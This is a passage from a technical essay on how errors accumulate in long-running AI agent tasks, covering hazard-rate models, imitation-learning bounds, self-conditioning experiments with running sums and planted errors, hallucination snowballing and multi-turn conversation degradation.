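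Even with recovery, the decay in this model is still exponential. With the 25% recovery rate, the surviving runs eventually fail at a steady rate of a little under 0.5% per step. LeCun's formula then applies again with a much smaller $e$, as it will in any model of this kind where some errors are irreversible and the probabilities stay fixed.

### Constant, rising and falling hazard

The probabilities may not stay fixed. The hazard $\lambda_t$ is the probability of a first failure at step $t$, given no failure before it. The chance of getting through $N$ steps is always

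$$S_N=\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-\lambda_t)$$

This does not assume independence, because each $\lambda_t$ is already conditional on the run having survived so far. If the hazard is constant, the product is $p^N$. If the hazard rises, long tasks are harder than the early steps suggest. This could happen if small flaws build up in the context and make a serious failure more likely. Long tasks are easier if the hazard falls, as it might for an agent that fails mostly by misunderstanding the task at the start.

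Exponential decay requires a hazard that stays above some minimum. If the hazard at step $t$ were 1% divided by $t$, about 87% of runs would get through a million steps. Nobody has shown that agents' hazard falls this way, but the example shows how much LeCun's conclusion depends on assuming a constant rate.

Raw records are a poor guide to which case applies. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have caused the later failures, or some files may be harder to edit.

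### The half-life of an agent

The best-known attempt to fit a hazard to real agents is *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). It uses data from METR, a research organisation that runs agents on tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled human. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life, so one that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Ord suggested that this happens because a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

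Under a constant hazard, the task length for 80% success is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times the length for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, METR estimated 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), puts the 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of the 50% ones. Human results fit a constant hazard less well. Humans completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, compared with a prediction of about 6% at 12 hours.

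In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis that fits a Weibull curve to the same kind of data:

$$S(t)=\exp\!\big[-(t/b)^k\big]$$

Here $b$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets the shape. A value of 1 means a constant hazard, a lower value a falling one, and a higher value a rising one. Estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. To see what this changes, take three agents that all complete half of their one-hour tasks:

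| Hazard | $k$ | Task length at 99% success | Task length at 80% success | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.6 | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 20% |
| Constant | 1 | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 6% |
| Rising | 1.5 | 3.6 minutes | 28 minutes | 0.4% |

A falling hazard improves the odds of success on very long tasks but makes near-perfect reliability harder to achieve on short ones. The figures in the 99% column depend heavily on the choice of curve, however. METR's preferred curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at that level of reliability are "deeply uncertain".

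*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tests the power law on a different set of 23,392 runs by ten models and reports that success falls faster than the law predicts. Qwen3 30B, for example, completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the power law predicts $0.758^4$, or 33%, and the model completed 22%. But the average for all ten models fell less than predicted. It went from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, compared with a predicted 34%, and rose slightly on very long tasks. Averaging over strong and weak models explains some of that gap, but these figures still don't support a general rule that success falls faster than the power law predicts.

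### Why a flat curve is weak evidence

All these curves compare different tasks, so none of them shows the hazard falling within a single run. Ord pointed out the main difficulty in a footnote to the original paper. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average hazard can appear to fall even when each task's hazard is constant.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent completes 84% of easy one-hour tasks and 6% of hard ones, for an average of 45%. For two-hour tasks the average is 36%, far above the 20% expected if all tasks had the same constant hazard. This happens even though the hazard stays constant within each task, because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by the one-hour mark and almost all the remaining successes are on easy ones.

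Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. A Weibull curve with $k$ below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task, provided that tasks differ in difficulty in the right way. More data of the same kind would not show which of these is true. The data count against a single constant hazard for all tasks, but they do not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, so the withdrawal of the half-life model went too far in that respect.

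Running the same task twice can help show whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task is to succeed. In the example above, both probabilities are 36%. In Zhao's model, the single task with the same chance of success as the two runs is shorter than two hours if the hazard rises within tasks, and longer if it falls.

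Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of falling hazards. In the older of two data releases, the main estimates for the five strongest models all pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer one, nine of ten did, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that humans had actually been timed on.

Even this method assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested that assumption with a chain of simple sums in which each answer feeds into the next. The prompt lists the numbers for every step, and a 48-step chain begins with the same 24 steps as its shorter version. Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a larger drop of 31.5 percentage points on longer chains. Most of Qwen3-8B's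 drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens.

Success can fall with task length because a longer task makes even the opening steps it shares with shorter ones harder. This is a good reason to doubt any rising or falling hazard estimated from a curve of task completion rates. Benchmark designers could fix much of the problem by recording whether each run is still correct at set checkpoints.

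### Why the imitation bound grows with the square

The calculations so far take the error rate as given. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour, offers a theory of where that rate comes from. Training a language model on text is a special case of imitation learning, with the writer as the expert and each token as an action.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic result. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it in a convenient form. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's average error rate in situations the expert gets into, let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Write $J(\hat\pi)$ for the learner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ for the expert's.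 Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the agent can leave the expert's path at any of $T$ steps, so the chance that it does is at most $T\epsilon$. The other arises because training doesn't cover what to do off the path, so in the worst case the agent gets every remaining step wrong, making up to $T$ errors.

A running total comes close to the worst case. Suppose the treasurer's agent makes a slip on one receipt in a thousand and never corrects it. With 100 receipts, about five of its totals will be wrong on average, because each slip spoils every later total. Doubling the number of receipts to 200 raises that average to about nineteen, almost four times as many.

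This quadratic growth is much slower than exponential growth, and it is an upper limit that some problems reach but many do not. Ross and colleagues also prove a limit of $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the limit grows only in proportion to $T$. But here $\epsilon$ must be the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into, so they designed DAgger to collect expert advice in those situations.

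### What log loss changes

For over a decade, many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that copying recorded behaviour is inherently bad for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this depends on how the learner is trained. They studied log loss, the same objective as teacher forcing, and proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

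$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In their notation $J$ is a reward, so the left side is how far the learner falls short of the expert. $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $n$ is the number of recorded runs, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models that training chooses among. The length of the task does not appear. If the task is pass or fail, $R$ is 1, and a long task needs no more recordings than a short one. If every step earns a point, $R$ grows in proportion to the length, and the shortfall grows no faster than that.

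This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's theorem because the theorem takes $\epsilon$ as fixed. A recording of a longer task contains more steps to learn from. Foster and colleagues show that training with log loss benefits from these extra steps, so the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run depends on the number of recordings, not on their length. The error rate per step must then fall roughly as $1/T$, so $T^2\epsilon$ grows only in proportion to $T$. Foster and colleagues' proof counts any departure as the loss of the whole reward, so it doesn't require the agent to recover from mistakes.

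The result rests on several assumptions:

- One of the candidate models behaves exactly like the expert.
- The same weights serve every step, as they do in a transformer. With separate weights for each step, the number of candidates grows with the length and the quadratic dependence can return.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

Writers plainly do not meet the last of these conditions. For experts who may act differently in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. This bound still does not depend on length for pass-or-fail tasks, but when every step earns a point, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the length.

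In experiments, a simulated walking robot and an agent playing an Atari game did no worse relative to their experts as the task got longer. Results for small language models were similar but less clear.

### When no candidate matches the source

The assumption that some candidate matches the expert exactly is the least plausible one for language models, since no model of limited size reproduces the whole distribution of human text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and find that error again depends on the length of the task.

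The squared Hellinger distance measures how far the model's distribution over whole sequences is from the source's, and it is zero when the two are identical. Even if the best candidate model is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the source and the training data is unlimited, training with log loss can select another candidate whose distance is on the order of $\varepsilon^2H$, where $H$ is the sequence length. This distance grows with $H$ until it reaches its maximum.

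Training can select the model that completes fewer long tasks without an error, because it minimizes average log loss per step rather than the share of tasks with errors. Suppose two bookkeeping models work on ledgers of 1,000 lines. Model A is perfect except on one ledger in a thousand, which is in an unfamiliar format, and there it gives each correct line a probability of only one third. Model B gives every correct line in every ledger a probability of 99.9%. A's average log loss per line is 0.0011 and B's is 0.0010, so training selects B. But A completes at least 99.9% of ledgers without an error, while B completes $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%.

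The problem is avoidable in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues give a method that compares candidates on whole sequences and comes within a constant factor of the best one, but it requires too much computation to use in practice. They also prove that no objective that sums per-token losses can avoid a factor of order $H$ in general. Their proof uses an example with separate models for each position and an extremely small initial mismatch, so it does not closely resemble a real transformer. For a simplified family of language models, they show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

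### From the theorems to deployed agents

In the theorems, the per-step error rate depends on the data, the objective and what the model can represent, whereas LeCun's argument treats it as an inherent property of autoregressive models. Errors need not accumulate with length if the model can represent a good match to the recorded behavior and there are enough full-length recordings. Without such a match, they can accumulate even with unlimited data. Real language models surely have this limitation to some degree, but a worst-case theorem doesn't estimate how much it affects them.

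Deployed agents also differ from the learners in these proofs. The proofs assume that the recordings and the final test come from the same kind of task, at the same length, so their guarantees don't cover an agent trained on one-hour jobs and deployed on week-long ones. Developers also train agents with rewards for success, which can teach behaviour that no expert demonstrated, including ways of recovering from mistakes. A harness that summarises or deletes old messages creates situations that may not appear in the recordings. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long horizons.

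The bounds are also averages over many runs, so a treasurer who has just spotted a wrong total can't use these theorems to find the probability that the next one is wrong too.

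## Self-conditioning and the experiment that isolates it

In self-conditioning, one wrong total makes the next more likely to be wrong. To test for it, an experimenter has to control what the model rereads. Sinha and colleagues did this in September 2025 and later published the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### A running sum with nothing to plan

The task resembles the treasurer's. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user gives one or more words, and the model looks up their numbers, adds them to its running total and replies with the new total. In the sample prompt, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the first total is 57. Adding "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) then brings it to −39.

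An agent can fail a real task because it chose a bad plan, lacked a fact, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. In this experiment, the words provide the plan and the dictionary provides the facts, so any failure comes from execution.

The score for each turn depends only on the change from the previous total, so one error does not make every later turn count as wrong. Taken literally, this rule also counts a correction as an error. If the treasurer's agent has a wrong total of 123 and a £12 receipt brings the true total to 125, an answer of 125 is marked wrong because the total changed by 2 instead of 12. This could distort the results for a model that can recompute the whole sum. It is unlikely to matter for models that must answer immediately, because even the largest ones tested could not reliably add more than six of these numbers in one turn.

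Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models of 4 to 27 billion, with one word per turn and no reasoning allowed. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

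Self-conditioning can't explain the 15-turn figure. Until a model makes its first mistake, it has no mistakes to reread, so the effect can't make the first mistake happen sooner. If a single error makes a task fail, self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of success. It matters for tasks that tolerate or repair some errors, and for agents that make small errors before a serious one.

### Rewriting the history

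To separate the effect of errors from the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They controlled what share of these were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

When the history is fully correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from the history's length. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers in the history rises comes from those errors.

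With a correct history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, but larger models lost less. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, stayed almost perfect. When the history contained wrong answers, accuracy fell steadily as their share rose, even for these three models. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning increases with model size, though a model that starts near 100% also has more accuracy to lose.

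They link this to the way models learn from examples in the context. The few worked examples in the prompt help the model do the task, but a history full of wrong totals is also a set of examples. Larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of their context, so there is no reason to expect greater size to fix the problem.

### What thinking changes

The Qwen3 thinking models behaved differently. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations:

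- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may have weakened its tendency to continue the context in the most likely way.
- The system removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have approached each new turn more independently.

They also read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. The user's words were all still in the context, so a thinking model could in principle rebuild the total without relying on its earlier answers. That protection would be real but narrow, like that of Huszár's position counter. An agent can't ignore its earlier output when that output contains something it can't rebuild, such as the only summary of deleted messages.

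Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same effect. The Gemma3 models kept reasoning only if their earlier reasoning stayed in the history. Without it, they copied the format of the bare answers and stopped reasoning. Sinha and colleagues therefore generated artificial reasoning for the earlier turns, with errors in it, and accuracy still fell as the error rate rose. If they had changed only the final answers, the model might have been reacting to the contradiction between correct working and wrong totals. The researchers consider even the generated reasoning hard to control, because an error can enter at the look-up or at the addition.

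The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right because the two groups of models differed in two ways. The thinking models were trained with reinforcement learning and did not have their earlier reasoning in context, while the Gemma3 models were prompted to reason and did have it. The comparison did not include a thinking model with its earlier reasoning in context, although several developers now run their models this way.

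Pai and Xian (2026) tested something close to it in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight thinking model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint for text, through a chain of 196 dependent tool calls. In the basic version, the tools did the arithmetic and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. With its earlier reasoning kept in the context, the model produced the right fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that finished on one provider's servers. (Another 71 runs never produced a fingerprint, including some the researchers aborted during development.) When Pai and Xian removed the reasoning, the success rate fell sharply. Moving the same text into the model's visible replies did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls.

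So deleting old reasoning is not a general fix. But this result doesn't rule out the second explanation, because reasoning serves different purposes in the two tasks. The model seems to have used its reasoning as working memory in the MD5 task, while in the running sum the visible reply already contains the total needed for the next turn. Old reasoning could help a model keep track of its work and also expose it to old mistakes.

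Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models also condition on this long reasoning, so errors could spread within a turn instead of between turns.

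*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) provides some evidence of self-conditioning in OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, which worked out eight moves at a time in a checkers puzzle. Later moves were more accurate when the first was correct, strongly so for GPT-5.2 and more weakly for o4-mini. Pushkin and Abbé did not edit the first move, so this is only a correlation. They also found that errors clustered at a few hard steps, where the models failed more than half the time. A model that starts in an easy part of the puzzle is likely to get both the first move and the next few right, even without self-conditioning.

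*FoE* (2026) traces errors within long reasoning and links each one to the nearest earlier error whose wrong value, rule or assumption it reuses. When models tried to correct themselves, they often changed the wording but kept the wrong value. Many of these links are errors carried forward, which the running-sum experiment deliberately excludes. Still, they show that a thinking model can be insensitive to its old answers but vulnerable to the text it is currently writing. Other experiments have found that failed drafts in the context mislead reasoning models.

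### Checking, voting and forgetting

Sinha and colleagues tried three remedies without further training. The most direct was to tell the model at every turn to check its last total and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check, which can go wrong in the same ways as the original calculation.

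Another remedy was majority voting, which meant sampling several answers from Gemma3 12B at each turn and keeping the most common one. The samples together used about as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have. Voting helped only slightly. It can remove a mistake that occurs in only one sample, but all the samples condition on the same history, so if that history leads them to the same mistake, the vote will preserve it.

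A sliding window, which shows the model only its most recent turns, worked better. Gemma3 12B improved as the window shrank. This suits a running sum because the last total contains everything the next turn needs, but few real tasks let an agent discard so much of its history. The window also shortens the context, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to hiding past mistakes. Any delay in the model's first mistake must come from the shorter context, because there are no earlier mistakes to hide.

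### Losing track without earlier errors

Self-conditioning is easy to confuse with difficulty keeping track of a value. Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of their task separately and found that models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers. When the user supplied each number directly and the model only had to keep the running total, accuracy declined slowly, so maintaining a value over many turns is itself a source of error.

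*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which tracks how models update a described situation step by step, found that models kept earlier errors and also changed correct facts that the latest step had not affected. Both problems grew quickly with the number of steps. The second can occur even when an agent's history contains no errors.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave a non-thinking Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 entries and left the model's own answers in its history. For each entry, the model had to add two numbers, raise a counter by one and flag any code it had already seen. The hazard of a flagging error rose from 0.2% per entry in the first half to 1.1% in the second. When Serval counted only entries that came before any error at all, the rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 entries to 5 in 385. These numbers are small, and Serval chose this analysis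 after seeing the data. But part of the rise was also built into the test, because only late entries could repeat a code from 150 or 300 entries earlier. An error rate that rises over a run is therefore not enough to show self-conditioning.

Unlike the running sum, the rest of the ledger barely deteriorated, so how quickly a model declines depends a lot on what it has to carry forward. Errors in copying codes and adding numbers stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per entry on one machine, and the counter never failed unless Serval interfered with the prompt. Serval attributes the difference to difficulty, since the counter only had to increase by one each time.

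### Planted errors and natural ones

The rewritten histories show that errors in the context can cause new errors, but because the experimenters chose those errors, the results don't measure how much of the decline in an ordinary run happens this way. A model's natural errors may be smaller and may cluster where the task is hard. They may also share a cause, such as a misread instruction, that would produce the next error even if someone deleted the previous one.

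*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested whether it matters who wrote the working that precedes a wrong answer. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was given correct working for school maths problems, followed by a planted wrong answer. It adopted the wrong answer 63% of the time when the working was pre-written and 69% of the time when the working was its own. Authorship of the working therefore made little difference, though the wrong answer was planted in both cases.

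Planted errors don't have to be plausible to lower a model's accuracy. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice question several times and filled in the earlier answers with randomly chosen wrong options. For three small open-weight models, accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one such answer and by 24% to 62% after five. In a separate test of seven models on graduate-level science questions, the planted option accounted for 75% to 99% of wrong choices after ten repetitions. If the models had picked among the three wrong options at random, that share would have been a third.

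Much of that is simple copying. But in the running-sum task, the correct total changes from turn to turn, so repeating an old answer doesn't explain why a wrong history does more harm than a correct one. However, Nam and colleagues give a reason to be careful about the thinking result. They found that three leading models' accuracy on spatial problems fell by 37% on average when the models' earlier replies contained a planted mistake. One of the three was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had up to 2,048 tokens for thinking.

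Training results suggest that planted and natural errors are not interchangeable. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on planted errors did not teach models to correct their own, even when those errors covered the plausible mistakes. Nam and colleagues likewise made models more robust to planted answers, but this did not reliably help the models correct themselves over several attempts.

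Another approach is to delete the model's own replies. Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, did this with questions about videos. The user revealed one clue per turn, and the video frames stayed in the context throughout. Deleting the model's earlier replies before it gave its final answer raised accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Deletion removes good replies along with bad ones and also shortens the context, so these gains reflect the overall effect of rereading earlier replies, not just the effect of errors in them. Planting a wrong answer tested the effect of errors more directly, and the results varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 fell from 48.2% to 46.0%, while Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 44.6% to 15.7%.

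The video results also fit the idea that thinking helps. Across 18 models, spreading the clues over several turns instead of listing them in one message lowered scores by an average of 21.8 points, on a scale where each model's score with everything in one paragraph is 100. The scores of OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-4.3, the only two models with a large token allowance, fell by 6.3 and 8.0 points. But Suresh and colleagues did not run the deletion test on either model, so it isn't clear whether their scores fell less because their old replies affected them less.

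Natural histories also contain repairs, which a history of bare wrong totals lacks. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had recovered from one error without help and then made another. The agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. A visible repair may serve as an example of how to fix that kind of mistake, or some types of error may be easy to fix every time. But if self-conditioning happens because the model treats its history as examples, corrections should act as examples too, and a history of mistakes followed by corrections should be less harmful than one where the mistakes went unnoticed.

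### When actions have effects

The running sum exists only in the conversation, but most agents act on something outside it. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar intervention in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks when none of its actions failed, but only 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the history. Task difficulty could produce this pattern, because harder tasks cause more failed actions and are also completed less often.

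Wang and colleagues therefore stopped runs partway through and inserted one to three failed actions that left the household unchanged. The agent then continued from the same situation with the same number of actions left. As a control, they inserted neutral turns of the same length. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points, first for insertions a quarter of the way through a run, then halfway through.

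| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra loss from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7, −4.3 | −0.9, −2.3 | 3.8, 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7, −6.0 | −3.8, −3.0 | 1.9, 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2, −8.8 | −5.6, −5.9 | 2.6, 2.9 |

The failures reduce task completion more than neutral turns do, which supports the finding from the running sum in a more realistic setting. But this extra effect is small, and with three inserted turns, neutral turns produce about two thirds of the same loss. The experiment also measures completed tasks, not new errors, so the agent may have lost time or followed a bad lead without making more invalid moves.

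Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, raise the more basic objection that the evidence for self-conditioning came from injected histories with no corresponding environment. In the running-sum task, correcting an earlier total in the history makes the total correct from then on. But if an agent has saved a wrong value to a database, correcting the transcript leaves the database wrong and makes the transcript false.

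The experiment used a benchmark where an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values and saving them. Researchers froze 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When they rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the right value, the share of the next few unfinished squares that ended up correct fell from 50% to 44%. When they left the mistake visible and added a note that identified it and gave the right value, the share rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

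These models were continuing another model's work, and the useful note revealed an answer, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly a model's own errors lead to new ones. It does show why a history with no visible errors, which was best in the running-sum experiment, can be bad for an agent, since a mistake in the record may be both a harmful example and the only sign that something needs fixing.

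### How steep the feedback is

Self-conditioning is a feedback loop, since errors raise the error rate, which produces more errors. Whether the loop gets out of hand depends on how strongly the error rate responds. A simple model makes this clear. It is an illustration, and nobody fitted it to data. Suppose the probability of an error on the next turn is

$$p = a + c\,x$$

where $x$ is the share of past turns that contain an error. The constant $a$ is the error rate with a clean history, and the slope $c$ is the strength of self-conditioning. In the long run, the share of errors in the history matches the rate at which the model makes them, so $p=x$ and

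$$x = \frac{a}{1-c}$$

With $a=0.01$, the long-run error rate is 2% if $c=0.5$ and 10% if $c=0.9$. At $c=1$ or above, the equation has no solution between 0 and 1, so the error rate keeps climbing towards 100% instead of settling at a lower level.

The average error rate can take a very long time to reach its long-run value:

| Slope $c$ | Turn 100 | Turn 10,000 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1% |
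| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 6.6% | 10% |

Each new turn changes the share of errors in the history less than the one before, because the history is longer. To halve the remaining distance to the long-run error rate, a run has to become about four times as long if the slope is 0.5, and about a thousand times as long if it is 0.9. So when the slope is steep, a model's error rate at turn 100 may still be far below its long-run rate. Sinha and colleagues avoided the need for such long runs by setting the history by hand.

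Their graph of accuracy at turn 100 against the injected error rate in effect measures this relationship. The error rate with a correct history gives $a$, and the steepness of the decline gives $c$. A real curve may not be straight, and it has to flatten before the error rate reaches 100%, but it can be read the same way. If 20% of the turns in a history contain errors, that share will rise if the model makes errors on 30% of new turns and fall if it makes them on 10%. A model could therefore recover from a few mistakes but get stuck at a high error rate after enough of them.

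In the simple model, a sliding window that hides old turns does not change the long-run error rate, because the share of errors settles at the same level among the last ten turns as among all turns. If a window keeps helping over a long run, either it lowers $a$ by shortening the context, or the number of visible mistakes matters as well as their share.

There is direct evidence that the number of errors matters, and not only their share. In the repeated questions of Nam and colleagues, every earlier answer was wrong, so the share of errors was always 100%, yet five wrong answers did more harm than one. In the household tasks of Wang and colleagues, however, three failed actions did about as much harm as one after adjusting for the extra turns. The repeated questions had the same wrong answer each time, which encourages copying, whereas the environment in the household tasks explicitly labelled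 the failures. A realistic slope would probably depend on which of these an agent's history resembles.

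## Errors a model can recognise but still follows

If someone asked the treasurer's agent in a fresh conversation whether 65 plus 18 is 93, it would almost certainly answer no. Thinking models also have plenty of room to check such things before they reply. Even so, most of the evidence suggests that a model's own mistakes can mislead it, though the damage varies a lot between models and tasks.

### Hallucination snowballing

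An early demonstration came from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Is this number prime? (The answer was always yes.)
- Did any US senator both represent this state and attend this college? (Always no.)
- Given a list of twelve flights, can a traveller get from one city to another? (Always no.)

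In these sets, a model that answers wrongly and then explains itself has to make a false claim that is easy to check. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. When asked about their own false claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, in which an early mistake leads the model to make further mistakes that it would not otherwise make.

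*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* attributes these errors to models answering before they reason. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, too little to settle a hard question such as whether a number is prime or whether a route connects two cities, so the first word was often a guess. The models then wrote explanations that agreed with it.

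Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But in about 95% of the cases GPT-4 still got wrong, its working contained a claim it could reject when asked about it separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT counted three flights out of a city when there were only two, and then invented the third.

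The two sessions differ in more than whether they contain the earlier mistake. Checking whether 13 divides a number is easier than finding a factor, and the right response to a false claim was always "no", which helps a model that tends to answer "no". The experiment shows that the models often had the knowledge they needed, but it does not measure how much the first word contributed to their errors.

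In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for the same pattern in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter model. From the smaller model to the larger, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%, which implies a fall from about 80% to 50% after a false one. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were more clustered. Part of this clustering must be because neighbouring claims tend to concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti tried to control for hard topics by using only answers that mixed true and false claims, but one answer can still have easy and hard stretches.

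Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers disagree in meaning, was also about 30% lower for later false claims in a run than for the first. A monitor that relies on the model's own uncertainty would therefore be least likely to catch errors that follow an earlier one.

### Answering before the facts are in

The first answer is even riskier if the user hasn't finished explaining the task. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school maths. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every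 15 minutes.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instruction was split across several messages instead of given all at once. Listing all the pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original score, so the rewording did little harm. The models could often still do the task on a good run. Their near-best scores fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

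Thinking didn't help here. The two thinking models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%. Their replies were also about a third longer than those of the other models, leaving more room for assumptions the user had never made.

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to premature answers. On programming and maths, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first gave a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of answering later. Each conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so if the researchers measured position relative to the conversation's actual length, a correct first answer would always fall in the last fifth.

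Better evidence comes from a version in which the user finished by restating every piece in one message. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the conversation began with that list, but only 76.6 when the list came after the usual piecemeal exchange. The model had the same information in both cases, stated just as clearly, so the earlier exchange lowered its score by 14 points. Parts of old answers also remained in the new ones, and correct programs from the piecemeal conversations were 27% longer than those written from a full instruction.

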